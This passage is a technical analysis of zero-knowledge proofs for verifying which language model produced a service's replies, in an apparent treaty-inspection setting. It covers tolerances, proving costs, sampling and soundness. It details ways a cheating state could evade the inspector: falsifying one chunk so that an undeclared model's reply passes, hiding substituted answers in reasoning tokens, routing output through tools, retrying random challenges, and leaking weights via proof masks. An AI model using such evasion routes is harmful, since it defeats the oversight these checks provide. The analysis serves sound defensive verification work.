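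In the earlier example, the exact sum is 100.8. Each of the two additions can be off by up to 0.5, so the permitted error is 1. Both 100 and 101 pass, whichever order the chip used, and 98 fails. For a real model, the permitted error follows from a "rounding contract" that the provider sets when it commits to the weights. The contract limits the error of each operation in each number format. For example, storing a number in the common 16-bit format may change it by at most about one part in 256.

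If the recorded sum is 101, the next block starts from exactly 101, so errors don't build up from layer to layer and the limits on them can stay tight. A proof that compared only the final scores would have to allow for the error accumulated across the whole model, so a similar but undeclared model might also pass. At the last step, the proof recomputes the token scores and their possible errors, and accepts either token when two scores are nearly tied.

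Statistical checks such as *TOPLOC*, by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), also allow for small differences in floating-point results, but the checker needs the weights.

#### Would it reject honest replies?

The limits are useful only if honest computation stays within them. Song tested this with five models on an Nvidia Blackwell GPU. All of the about 1.85 million blocks from matrix products and expert layers stayed within their limits, as did all 1.96 million rows from other operations.

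This is encouraging, but Song's target is at most one failure in about a million replies. If the blocks were independent, 1.85 million successes would rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 1.6 per million blocks. A proof checks hundreds of blocks, so the test alone can't rule out a failure every few thousand replies. To reach the target, Song has to rely on the mathematical error bounds and on the assumption that the GPU software satisfies the contract. A software update could break that assumption, so the provider would have to test the new version before using it.

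#### How much may deviate

By default, the proof tolerates blocks outside their limits as long as they make up less than half of the computation. If they make up half or more, each random sample has at least an even chance of finding one, so the probability that all 105 samples miss is at most $2^{-105}$. A prover that tried $2^{64}$ times would succeed with a probability of about $2^{-41}$.

Song applies the threshold separately to reading the prompt and to writing the reply. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, the writing accounts for only about 5% of the computation. With a single threshold for the whole computation, the proof could pass even if the entire reply were wrong.

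An allowance of half is generous, but using a different model for the whole request would still exceed it, because practically every block would fail. In Song's measurements, even reducing the precision of all matrix products made blocks worth 68% of the computation fail.

The limits also let through changes smaller than a rounding error. In a long text, attention gives most earlier tokens almost no weight, so leaving them out barely changes the result. In tests with Qwen3-4B that selected these tokens ideally, Song found that a provider could skip 34–55% of the computation at lengths of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. If the proof also checked one more recorded value, the provider could skip 19–37%. A customer paying for the full computation may object, but this matters less to the inspector because the declared weights still produce the reply to within rounding.

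### Prompts, sampling and the rest of the service

A proof can match the arithmetic exactly and still describe something simpler than the ministry's chatbot. The chatbot may read a hidden prompt, draw tokens at random, reason at length before it answers, and consult other programs. FlashProve doesn't cover random sampling, and its limit of 1,024 tokens leaves little room for long prompts or reasoning. Sable and the design of FlashProve-Next go further:

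| Part of the service | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden prompt | The user has to see it | Covered, and stays hidden |
| Random sampling | Covered | Covered, with the provider's settings |
| Hidden reasoning | The user has to see it | Covered, and stays hidden |
| Stored results for repeated text | Same as computing them again | Covered, with a record of how they arose |
| Results from tools | Part of a new visible prompt | Covered as input, but may be false |

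In Song's scheme, the provider keeps its prompt hidden from the inspector but has to commit to it before knowing the question, so it can't use the prompt to insert another model's answer. The provider also pads the prompt to a standard length so that the inspector doesn't learn how long it is.

Sable's integer sampling rule never draws a token less than about one eight-thousandth as likely as the top choice. Ordinary sampling occasionally does, so a reply from standard software could fail for this reason alone. In Song's design, the random draws depend on a secret key the provider has committed to, a random number from the client, and another from the provider. The provider picks a new number for every attempt, so it could run a request several times and return the reply it likes best. Song explicitly does not protect against this. The first version of Song's design also excludes user-chosen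 sampling settings, which Sable's statement can include.

Many models write long, hidden reasoning text before the visible answer. Song counts these hidden tokens together with the visible ones and carries them into later turns of the conversation in encrypted form. Each new proof must show that the model read the same reasoning text as before.

Counting reasoning and answer tokens together weakens the guarantee for the answer. Suppose model 5 writes 900 tokens of reasoning and the ninth model writes the 100-token answer. Only 10% of the tokens break the sampling rule, far below the default threshold of one half. If the state also runs model 5 over the substituted answer to produce a valid record, the proof passes even though the ninth model wrote everything the inspector can see. Lowering the threshold to 10% wouldn't help much, because slightly longer reasoning would bring the answer's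 share below it again. The inspector would need a separate threshold for visible tokens.

**Caches.** When many conversations start with the same prompt, a service usually stores the keys and values for that prompt and reuses them. In Sable's integer arithmetic, the stored values are identical to freshly computed ones, so the proof doesn't need to treat them differently. In floating point, the stored values may differ in their last digits if they were computed in a batch of a different size. Song therefore requires the provider to keep the record of the original computation, which each new proof can sample even if an earlier proof already covered it.

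**Tools.** A chatbot may search the web or run a program and then read the result. Song's proof shows that the committed model read this result and continued from it, but not where the result came from. If the state presented its ninth model as a tool, model 5 could pass on that model's output. An inspector who accepts proofs for such services would also have to know which tools the services use and whether any is a language model.

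The same applies to other models that run alongside the chatbot. Some services use a second model to summarise the hidden reasoning, block certain requests, or shorten long conversations to fit the context. The first version of FlashProve-Next leaves all of these out, and Song suggests a separate commitment for each. A state that shows its users summaries written by a small model would have to add that model to its declared list and prove the summaries too.

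## What the proofs cost for large models

A single proof costs very little. Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove a 4,096-token sequence through Qwen2.5-32B, which Solberg puts at 6.4 cents at a public rental price of 2.50 dollars an hour. If an inspector challenged 5,000 replies of that length a year, one GPU could prove them all in under six days, for about 320 dollars. But to prove everything a service produces, the state would need 70 to 95 GPUs making proofs for every GPU that serves users, based on FlashProve's figures.

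### Measured times

Most of the published figures come from developers who measured their own systems, and two come from a competitor. According to Infobae, Anthropic's report on FlashProve says that VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick. The report also cites Attestable, a company that claims 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but has published no code. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable's figures are early results on one H100, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes SLP, a system that proves only a few randomly chosen parts of each run.

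| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024, historical) | LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 2,048 | One A100 | 803 s | – | – | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | – | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s | – | – | Yes |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million | 512 | 24-core CPU | 174 tokens a minute | 10.7 MiB | 1–3.7 s | Yes |
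| SLP (September 2026) | Llama 2, 70 billion | At most 8 | CPU server with 2 TB of memory | 1,259 s for 5 of 163 parts | 4.34 MiB | 46.3 s | No |
| VerInf (reported 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,000 | – | 14.3 hours | – | – | – |
| Attestable (reported 2026) | – | Up to about 16,000 | One H100 | 53–77 tokens a second | – | – | – |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 × 1,024 | One H100 | 223 s (110 tokens a second) | 18.78 MB per request | 17–21 s | Yes |
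| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s | No |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 16,384 | One RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s | No |

Dashes mark missing figures. DeepProve's speed and checking time come from the paper by Gailly and colleagues. The hardware, sequence length and proof size come from the software's README, *deep prove*. The README also lists a speed of 67 tokens a minute, which is apparently an older figure.

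FlashProve reaches 110 tokens per second only when it proves 24 requests together, so each customer waits nearly four minutes. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on outsourced inference and not Meta's model of the same name, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one next token after a 1,024-token prompt, or about 17 tokens per second counting the prompt. In a batch, each request uses only 9.3 seconds of GPU time, so an inspector who sends challenges one at a time and wants each answered immediately increases the GPU time per proof about sixfold.

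FlashProve is about 5,700 times faster than VerInf per token in a batch, but only about 900 times faster on a single request. Infobae's account doesn't say what hardware VerInf ran on, so hardware differences may explain part of either gap.

Sable's times exclude one-time setup on a new machine, where the first proof took 1,530 seconds because the software had to compile its GPU programs. They also exclude committing to the weights, which a state does once per model.

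### Cost per parameter and token

Solberg compares systems of different sizes by dividing the proving time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. For zkLLM this gives

$$\frac{803\ \text{s}}{13.0\times10^{9}\times 2{,}048} \approx 30.2\ \text{picoseconds},$$

where a picosecond is a trillionth of a second. For a mixture of experts, Solberg counts only the parameters that each token uses, which for Llama 4 Maverick is 16.15 billion of 400.7 billion. FlashProve then comes to 0.56 picoseconds, and Sable to between 0.48 and 0.75 on Qwen2.5-32B.

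FlashProve therefore needs about 54 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM did two years earlier, and Sable needs 40 to 64 times less. Better hardware explains part of the gain. Solberg's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100 that zkLLM used, and a higher clock speed. In Solberg's cost model, that GPU is about equal to the H100 that FlashProve used. If speed grew in proportion to the number of cores, hardware would explain a factor of 3.5, leaving a factor of 15 for FlashProve and 11 to 18 for Sable. The higher clock speed would reduce these remaining factors slightly, so better methods and software probably account for roughly a tenfold gain. Smaller primes are one likely source of that gain. Careful programming is another, since successive changes to Sable's software cut the time for its 4,096-token proof from 133 to 92 seconds on the same GPU.

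The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the three systems prove different statements and Sable doesn't hide the weights.

Earlier estimates greatly overstated how long such proofs take. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking inference when its results vary, repeats an extrapolation from *TOPLOC* that zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply, plus 23 days for commitments. The calculation multiplies 803 seconds and 986 seconds by 2,000, as if every token needed its own proof and its own commitment to the model. But zkLLM's 803 seconds already covered a sequence of 2,048 tokens, so proving such a reply took about 13 minutes, and a commitment made once can be reused for every later proof.

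DeepProve's claimed speed-up also depends on how many tokens zkGPT's proof covers. Gailly and colleagues say DeepProve is 20 to 60 times faster than the state of the art. The README lists zkGPT at about 0.05 tokens per second, which fits its 21.8-second proof only if that proof covers a single token. DeepProve's 174 tokens per minute is 58 times that rate. Solberg declines to normalise zkGPT's result because its paper doesn't state the number of tokens. If the proof covered a longer sequence, most of DeepProve's advantage would disappear.

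DeepProve's proving time on GPT-2 works out to about 2,800 picoseconds per parameter per token, some 5,000 times FlashProve's. But most of that gap comes from comparing a CPU with a GPU and a tiny model with a huge one, so it is weak evidence of which method is better.

### The baseline behind the overhead

Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used serving program, running the same model in eight-bit floating point (FP8) on eight H100s. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM across runs and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. The ratio probably rises with load because vLLM uses its GPUs more efficiently when it has more requests, while the prover's speed hardly changes. At 110 tokens per second for the prover, the ratios imply that each serving GPU processed about 7,900 tokens per second across runs and about 10,300 at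 the heaviest load.

As both Ticong and Song point out, the baseline is the time vLLM takes to read a prompt. A service writes replies much more slowly, because the model needs a separate pass for each token and the GPU spends much of each pass fetching weights from memory. The prover needs the same time for a token whether the model read it or wrote it. A service whose tokens are mostly in replies therefore has a lower overhead than Anthropic's figures suggest.

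In Solberg's measurements, the GPU spent about 0.11 milliseconds on each prompt token and 1.85 milliseconds on each reply token when SGLang served Qwen2.5-32B in eight-bit form to 32 users at once. Sable needs about 15.4 milliseconds to prove either kind of token when it handles four sequences together. Proving therefore takes about 139 times as long as serving for prompt tokens and 8 times as long for reply tokens. For the whole job, with prompts of 4,096 tokens and replies of 512, it takes about 51 times as long.

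A slow baseline can also make a proof's overhead look small. Solberg reports an overhead of 41 to 50 for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B, measured against Solberg's own program for serving the integer version. Against SGLang in FP8, the overhead for the same 4,096-token request is about 90. Solberg's figure for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B is 17, but only because the integer serving program is slow, taking 201 milliseconds to write each of that model's tokens. When Solberg counts only the time to read the prompt, the overhead is 41.

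### Proving the output of 1,000 GPUs

Suppose the state has 1,000 GPUs serving users, all as busy as the ones in Anthropic's test. Proving everything they compute would take 72,000 to 94,000 more GPUs of the same kind. Proving a random 1% of requests would take 720 to 940 more, and proving one request in 10,000 would take seven to ten.

These figures assume that the fleet only reads prompts. In Solberg's test with longer replies, the overhead for the whole job was a little over a third of the overhead for reading alone. If the same held for FlashProve, the state would need roughly 26,000 to 34,000 GPUs to prove everything. This estimate is rough because the models and GPUs differ, and FlashProve can't yet prove sequences as long as those in Solberg's test. Proving everything would still be infeasible for a large provider, since the proofs would take up nearly all of its computers.

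The inspector would also struggle to check every proof. At 7,900 tokens per second per GPU, the fleet would process about 7,700 requests of 1,024 tokens every second. Their proofs would total 145 gigabytes per second, or about 12.5 petabytes a day. Checking one proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so it would be more efficient to give each thread its own proof. Even then, she would need about 160,000 threads to keep up. With a 1% sample, she would receive 125 terabytes a day and need about 1,600 threads, which is manageable for a well-funded agency but hardly for a small office.

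Since the proofs are not needed immediately, the state could run the provers at night, when serving GPUs may be idle. This would make better use of the hardware but would not reduce the total work.

### What makes large models expensive to prove

#### Active parameters and total parameters

FlashProve can handle a model of 400 billion parameters because each token passes through only about 16 billion of them. At the same rate of 0.56 picoseconds per parameter, one GPU would need 0.056 seconds to prove each token from a model that used 100 billion parameters per token, or about 18 tokens per second. Proving a 10,000-token answer, including hidden reasoning, would take over nine minutes even if attention added no time.

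OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how many parameters their most capable models have or how many each token uses, so outsiders can't do this calculation for those models. They can only make an estimate by multiplying a guess about a model's size by a rate measured on another model.

The unused parameters aren't free either. Sable's proof of Qwen3-30B-A3B has to open a commitment to all 30.5 billion weights, although a token uses only 3.3 billion. Its cost per active parameter is 3.4 to 6.3 picoseconds, many times that of the dense Qwen2.5-32B. Proving several sequences together spreads this cost. Four sequences of 4,096 tokens take 182 seconds, against 85 for one. If the time grows in a straight line, about 52 seconds go on work that the sequences share and 32 on each sequence. For Qwen2.5-32B the same calculation gives 39 and 54 seconds. (Some of the shared time is the GPU waiting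 for small steps to finish, which also matters less in a larger batch.)

#### Long contexts

Attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of pairs. FlashProve largely avoids this growth by stopping at 1,024 tokens. In Sable's measurements, four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens take 253 seconds to prove, while one sequence of 16,384 takes 398. Both contain the same number of tokens, but the long sequence has four times as many pairs. The extra 145 seconds therefore cover three-quarters of its pairs, so attention takes about 193 seconds, or about half of the proof time.

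If proving time kept growing this way, a conversation of 131,072 tokens would take nearly four hours to prove, and almost nine-tenths of that time would go to attention. Sable can't yet prove a conversation that long. In a test with only four layers, a sequence of 32,000 tokens needed more than the GPU's 96 gigabytes of memory.

Proof time also depends on the model's design. Qwen3-32B is about as large as Qwen2.5-32B but has 64 attention heads instead of 40. Its proof takes 1.32 times as long at 4,096 tokens and 1.68 times as long at 16,384.

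#### Memory

The prover needs a lot of system memory as well as GPU memory, because a large model's weights and the record of its computation don't fit on the GPU. Solberg reports about 260 gigabytes for FlashProve, and Help Net Security reports about 290. Sable needs up to 188 gigabytes on Qwen2.5-32B.

Lim and Yong's software stores each weight of Llama-2-70B in eight bytes, which takes 560 gigabytes of memory, and then converts it into a 32-byte number for the proof system, which takes another 2.24 terabytes. Their first attempt, on a machine with 503 gigabytes, failed while loading the model. They then kept the weights on disk and converted a few at a time, which reduced peak memory to about 387 gigabytes for loading and 60 for the commitments. Good engineering can therefore mostly overcome memory limits, at least on the CPU. GPU memory is harder to work around because it limits how many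 sequences the prover can combine. Sable ran out of GPU memory when Solberg tried eight sequences of 4,096 tokens at once.

#### Proof size

A single Sable proof is 6 to 27 times as large as a FlashProve proof, but it covers more text, so their sizes per token are much closer. FlashProve's proofs take up about 18 kilobytes per token. Sable's take up 34 kilobytes per token when a proof covers one 4,096-token sequence and 15 when it covers four.

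More than half of a Sable proof consists of the values that the prover reveals so the inspector can check its commitments. At 4,096 tokens, the prover commits to 32,600 columns of numbers. It opens each column at 153 places and reveals four four-byte values at each place, a total of 76 MiB. The size therefore depends more on the number of columns than on the number of tokens. Solberg reduced the proof from 360 to 134.8 MiB by packing small tables into shared columns, sharing Merkle paths and making related changes.

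The checking time should fall too. Checking a 4,096-token proof takes 18.8 seconds, but the compiled part of the verifier accounts for only 1.3 of them, and most of the rest is Python overhead. Solberg estimates that a fully compiled version would take a few seconds. With the recursive proof that Solberg plans, the inspector would also no longer need the large file.

### Combining requests and using more machines

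Several requests can share one proof. Lim and Yong tested this with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, by placing short requests side by side in one long sequence and blocking attention between them. When they replaced the text of the neighbouring requests, the output of the remaining one didn't change. Proving twelve requests together took 181.9 seconds. Proving them separately would have taken an estimated 1,188 seconds, about 6.5 times as long.

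Combining requests doesn't weaken a proof that checks the whole computation, but placing them in one sequence can change a reply. TinyLlama takes each token's position into account, and the second request starts at a later position than it would on its own, so rounding can produce a different reply. An honest state might therefore fail to prove some of its own replies unless it serves its users with the same arrangement it uses in the proof.

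Splitting the work across more machines produces a proof sooner. Gailly and colleagues raised DeepProve's speed from 174 to 1,855 tokens a minute this way, and Wang's separate layer proofs can also be distributed. But each proof still takes about the same number of GPU-hours, or slightly more, so adding machines can help a state answer a challenge within a day but doesn't reduce the computation it needs to prove all its traffic.

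### Proving only some of the layers

The prover can save work by proving only part of each run. SLP divides TinyLlama's computation into 47 chunks and proceeds in three steps.

1. The prover commits to the numbers that pass between the chunks.
2. A random challenge selects some of the chunks.
3. The prover proves those chunks, and always the first and last as well, which tie the computation to the prompt and the reply.

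Lim and Yong proved the same run at five settings. The last column gives the chance of catching a prover that cheated in exactly one of the 45 chunks that could be randomly selected.

| Chunks proved | Time | Proof size | Chance of catching one false chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5 s | 75.5 KiB | 0% |
| 4 | 159.1 s | 1.25 MiB | 4.4% |
| 7 | 276.8 s | 1.77 MiB | 11.1% |
| 12 | 324.7 s | 5.08 MiB | 22.2% |
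| 47 | 1,256.1 s | 25.98 MiB | 100% |

If a lazy provider skipped many layers, many chunks would be false, and even a small sample would probably include one. If 23 of the 45 chunks were false, the five random checks in the third row would miss them all only about 2% of the time.

A state running an undeclared ninth model needs to falsify only one chunk, the second-to-last. As with NanoZK's layers, it can replace that chunk's output with numbers that make the last chunk produce the ninth model's reply. An inspector who checks proofs of seven chunks would miss the false one almost nine times in ten.

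She would learn more from full proofs of fewer replies. In the time it takes to prove one reply completely, the state could prove seven chunks from each of about four and a half replies. If all the replies came from the ninth model and the state used the one-chunk trick each time, she would catch it with a probability of about 41% using the partial proofs, and with near certainty using the full proof. The row with 12 chunks gives about 62%, which is still lower than for the full proof. Sampling layers is worthwhile only against a cheater who is trying to save computing time, which this state is not trying to do.

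Larger models have more chunks, so a random check is less likely to catch a false one. For Llama-2-70B, Lim and Yong proved three random chunks out of 161, plus the first and last. A single false chunk would escape 98% of such checks. An even chance of catching fraud of this kind would take 37 independent checks, and a 95% chance would take 160. Several requests combined in one proof count as only one check, because they share a single random selection.

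The 70-billion-parameter run does not show that such proofs are fast at that size either, because the 1,259 seconds leave out the integer run of the model itself. That step took over 97% of the time per inference because the software ran it on a single processor thread. The model could also take in at most eight tokens.

Random selection needs an inspector, or at least a source of random numbers that the state can't influence. If the state derives the selection from its own commitments, as in the Fiat–Shamir method, it can keep trying until the selection misses the false chunk. In Lim and Yong's test on GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. With three random chunks selected out of 161, the first attempt would nearly always miss the false one. The state therefore has to register exactly one set of commitments for a reply before anyone draws the random number, and must not be able to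 start again under a new request number.

SLP also gives up zero knowledge, so the state could not use it for secret weights without further work.

### Checking smaller pieces

Song's FlashProve-Next also takes random samples, but from much smaller blocks of the computation, and it hides the weights. Lowering its threshold for bad computation from the default of one half to 30% takes about twice the work, and lowering it to 20% takes three times the work. No practical threshold would catch a single false block, so catching the trick of replacing one set of numbers requires separate checks on how the blocks connect and on the reply's tokens.

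So far this hasn't reduced the computing time a proof needs. One proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth of the parameters of Qwen2.5-32B, took 450 seconds of GPU time with only 153 samples, which is enough if the random numbers come from outside. Sable proves every step of Qwen2.5-32B in a fifth of that time, but it doesn't hide anything. Song argues that the work depends on the blocks sampled and not on the size of the model, so the method should compare better as models grow. Song also expects a new way of committing to attention's stored keys and values to reduce the extra computation for long contexts more than a hundredfold. No complete proof of a large model with hidden weights supports either claim yet. A test with Qwen3-30B-A3B took 1.49 seconds, but it covered only one part of the statement and used public weights.

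*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes the method that cuts the work most. The prover commits to a record of the computation in a Merkle tree, then opens the entries along a few random paths through the network, without proving the arithmetic. On Llama-2-7B and an image classifier, this reduces the proving time from minutes to milliseconds. However, the inspector sees the opened entries, and she cannot detect a false step outside the chosen paths. Both are serious drawbacks for a state that wants to keep its weights secret from an inspector who suspects deliberate fraud.

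## How far each side could trust the proof

The inspector risks accepting a false proof, and the state risks revealing secrets through the proofs it provides. The first risk, at least, can be expressed as a number, called the soundness error.

### How often a false proof could pass

Sable's error of $2^{-103}$ applies to a single challenge. In FlashProve-Next, Song aims for an error of $2^{-40}$ (about one in 1.1 trillion) over a service's whole lifetime, including every proof the provider abandons or retries, up to $2^{64}$ challenge hashes. With that many hashes, Sable's bound is $2^{-39}$, so the two are about equally strong.

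A state could well compute more than $2^{64}$ hashes. At ten billion hashes a second per GPU, 1,000 GPUs would compute that many in three weeks, and 100,000 GPUs would compute about $2^{75}$ in a year. Sable's bound would then be about one in 300 million, which should still satisfy the inspector.

Part of Sable's 103-bit figure comes from the computation needed for each retry. Before the prover learns which places in its codewords it must open, it has to find a number whose hash meets a condition that only about one number in a billion ($2^{30}$) meets. An honest prover does this search once per proof, but a cheater has to repeat it for every attempt. Solberg counts this work as 30 of the 103 bits, so a false claim might get past the openings with a probability as high as $2^{-73}$.

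### Randomness from the inspector

Retrying is a much bigger problem when a proof checks only a sample of the computation. At FlashProve-Next's default threshold of one half, each sample halves a cheat's chance of escaping detection. It therefore takes 64 samples to offset $2^{64}$ retries, 40 to reach the target of $2^{-40}$, and one more because Song reserves half of the permitted error for other steps. That makes 105 samples for each of three groups (reading the prompt, writing the reply, and choosing the tokens), or 315 in all.

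If the inspector supplies the random numbers after the state has committed to its record, the state can't retry in private. For this case, Song offers a setting with 153 samples, which allows for $2^{30}$ draws (about a billion) and relaxes the target error from $2^{-40}$ to $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. Keeping the target at $2^{-40}$ would take 213 samples, so nearly two-thirds of the reduction in samples comes from preventing retries and the rest from accepting a larger error. An inspector who makes 5,000 challenges a year would need only about 100,000 draws in twenty years, so by the same formula she could meet the $2^{-40}$ target with 174 samples.

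The verifier must not accept the 153-sample version if the state draws the samples itself, because the state could keep redrawing until the samples missed the false entries. With 51 samples in each group, a record that is half false escapes detection once in $2^{51}$ attempts. If each attempt took only one hash, the 1,000 GPUs would find such a draw in under four minutes. With 105 samples per group, they would need about 130 billion years.

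Outside randomness for the sampling doesn't protect the rest of the proof. Song points out that a prover can keep a lucky result from one step and use its remaining attempts on the next, so a cheating prover's chance of passing must be small at every step. FlashProve-Next therefore draws its algebraic challenges from a number system with about $2^{192}$ elements.

The order of events matters too. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) proposes a procedure for checking training runs that would also work here. The developer publishes a chain of hashes of its records and the auditor signs the end of the chain before anyone opens the seed that selects what to check. If the state dropped out after seeing the seed, the inspector would have to count that as a failed check. To convince a third country that nobody had rigged the seed,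 each side could publish the hash of a random string beforehand and reveal the string later, and they could combine the two strings to make the seed.

### Assumptions that have to last for decades

The error bounds hold only if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The systems differ in which problems they rely on:

| Assumption | Where it matters | Effect of a large quantum computer |
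|---|---|---|
| A standard hash function is secure | Sable, FlashProve, FlashProve-Next | Makes attacks faster, but longer hashes can compensate |
| A hash function designed for proof circuits is secure | FlashProve-Next | The same |
| Discrete logarithms on elliptic curves are hard | zkLLM | Breaks it |
| Somebody deleted the secret numbers from the setup | Groth16 and similar short proofs | Breaks the curves these proofs also need |
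| Damaged codewords are easier to detect than anyone has proved | Some hash-based systems that open fewer places | None known |

**Hash functions.** FlashProve-Next uses BLAKE3 or SHA-3 for its challenges, but inside the proof it uses Poseidon2, a function from 2023 that takes far fewer equations to prove. Song has to assume that the prover computed every Poseidon2 hash in its record, and calls this a heuristic common to such systems. Solberg uses BLAKE3 throughout to avoid relying on another hash function, though this makes the circuit for the planned recursive proof larger. Solberg's approach seems better for a treaty. If two states distrusted each other's standards, they could hash every commitment with two functions, one chosen by each side, so that a cheater would have to find a collision in both.

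**Elliptic curves.** A large quantum computer could run Shor's algorithm, which computes discrete logarithms quickly. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) reports Google's conclusion that first-generation quantum computers will break elliptic-curve keys in as little as nine minutes. Once such machines existed, Pedersen commitments would still hide the state's weights but would no longer bind the state to them, so the inspector could not trust a new proof, even one about an old reply. A proof she had checked and dated before then would still be good evidence.

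Groth16, which Jens Groth published in 2016, shrinks a proof to a few hundred bytes but requires a trusted setup. Its public parameters come from secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs. Many people can create the parameters together, and forgery is infeasible if at least one of them deletes their share. The inspector could take part, but a country that joined the treaty later would have to trust one of the original participants. *Security and trust model*, part of the documentation for the general-purpose proof system ProveKit, describes an optional Groth16 layer around a hash-based proof and warns that a quantum computer could break this layer. An inspector who receives a few thousand proofs a year can store the larger hash-based proofs and leave out the Groth16 layer.

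Sable's 153 openings per column follow from theorems about how reliably checking a few random places in a codeword reveals damage. A stronger proximity conjecture would have allowed about half as many openings and a smaller proof, which gives developers a reason to rely on it. But in 2025 Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart disproved several conjectures of this kind, so a treaty should require the proven bounds.

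Hash-based proofs look like the best choice for an agreement meant to last, but they too need a larger margin against quantum computers. Grover's algorithm searches through $N$ possibilities in about $\sqrt N$ steps. According to ProveKit, a 256-bit hash would keep roughly 128 bits of security against it. A state searching for a favourable challenge in Sable would expect to need about $2^{52}$ quantum steps instead of about $2^{103}$ hashes. One machine performing a million hashes a second would still take over a century, and a hundred such machines would be only ten times faster. Song makes no security claim against quantum attackers. If the inspector supplies the challenges herself, the state has nothing to search for, even with a quantum computer.

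A system designed to resist quantum computers may still turn out to be weak. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affects systems in use, but both suggest that a treaty should let the parties replace a hash function. While the old function was still secure, the state would have to commit to its weights again with the new one and prove that both commitments are to the same weights.

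### Whether the software matches the mathematics

A programming error is probably a much greater risk than a lucky guess. The security firm OtterSec (2026) broke the soundness of six proof systems, so that each would accept a false computation. The six may not be typical, but experienced teams make such mistakes too. Google published its quantum result as a zero-knowledge proof, which let readers check the claim without seeing the quantum circuit. Two weeks later, Trail of Bits exploited flaws in Google's code to produce a proof of an apparently better circuit, without having made any scientific advance. Google has corrected the code, and its scientific claims still stand.

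#### What FlashProve's formal proofs cover

FlashProve uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that its protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. It also includes a verifier written in Lean, with a proof that this verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The Lean verifier is slow, so a faster one in C++ is provided for daily use, but it has no such guarantee. Help Net Security reports that the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. This is more reassuring about ordinary proofs than about forgeries, because a forger would look for an untested case.

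Anthropic warns that FlashProve exists in three versions (the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code) and doesn't promise that they match. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions mean what the reader thinks. An inspector might see a correct theorem about "the output" and assume that it covers the whole reply, when by default a FlashProve proof covers one token. Somebody has to compare the Lean statements with the claim in the treaty, and the developers provide an interactive visualiser to help.

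Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* shows that the comparison can reveal errors. The company, which develops proof systems, had claimed in a paper that one of its protocols was perfectly zero-knowledge, meaning that simulated proofs have exactly the same distribution as real ones. Formal checking showed that the two distributions were very close but not identical, and that even this held only for a verifier who follows the protocol.

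Formal proofs often cover only parts of a system. Axiom's *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* reports Lean proofs that two hash circuits are correct for every input and omit no necessary equation. That would rule out the kind of gap Solberg deliberately created by removing a range check from Sable, but only in those two circuits. Gunton, writing on an Ethereum Foundation site, reviews a larger verification effort on SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computer program ran correctly. The effort established strong properties for certain parts, but reviewers later found gaps beyond the known limits. Singh (2026), in *Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)*, describes a system whose circuits were formally verified but whose code for generating challenges had three bugs, one of which let a prover reuse an old proof for a different public input.

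FlashProve-Next comes with 696 definitions and theorems in Lean, but Song's main theorem assumes that the circuit correctly expresses the claim and that the test for damaged codewords works. Sable has no machine-checked proof yet.

#### What the inspector can do about it

She could have her own experts write a verifier from the published specification and accept a proof only if it passes both theirs and FlashProve's. With only a few thousand proofs a year, she could probably run the slow Lean verifier as well. She would have to arrange for FlashProve's maintenance, since Ticong notes that the repository labels it an unmaintained research artifact.

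She should also keep every proof. At 18.78 megabytes each, 5,000 FlashProve proofs take up about 94 gigabytes. If somebody later found a flaw in the verifier, she could run the corrected version on them all. Any forgery that relied on the flaw would then fail. Honest proofs would still pass unless the correction changed how the challenges are computed, in which case the state would have to prove the old replies again.

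#### Why the state should write its own prover

FlashProve's prover has no formal verification, but this needn't worry the inspector, because a correct verifier rejects false proofs whatever program made them. The state has more reason to worry, because zero knowledge depends on the prover adding fresh random numbers, called masks, to the values it reveals. Song warns that if the prover restored its memory from a backup and used the same masks twice, an observer could cancel the masks by subtracting one proof from the other.

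A prover supplied by a rival could also leak weights on purpose. It could choose masks that look random but contain encrypted pieces of the model, and the proofs would still pass. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes, which leaves plenty of room for this. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, writing about verification chips, argue that trust between states can't rest on any single firm's supply chain. The same applies to a program that reads a state's secret weights. The state could write its own prover from the specification, run it on a machine with no network connection, and hand over only the finished proofs.

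### What an honest proof still reveals

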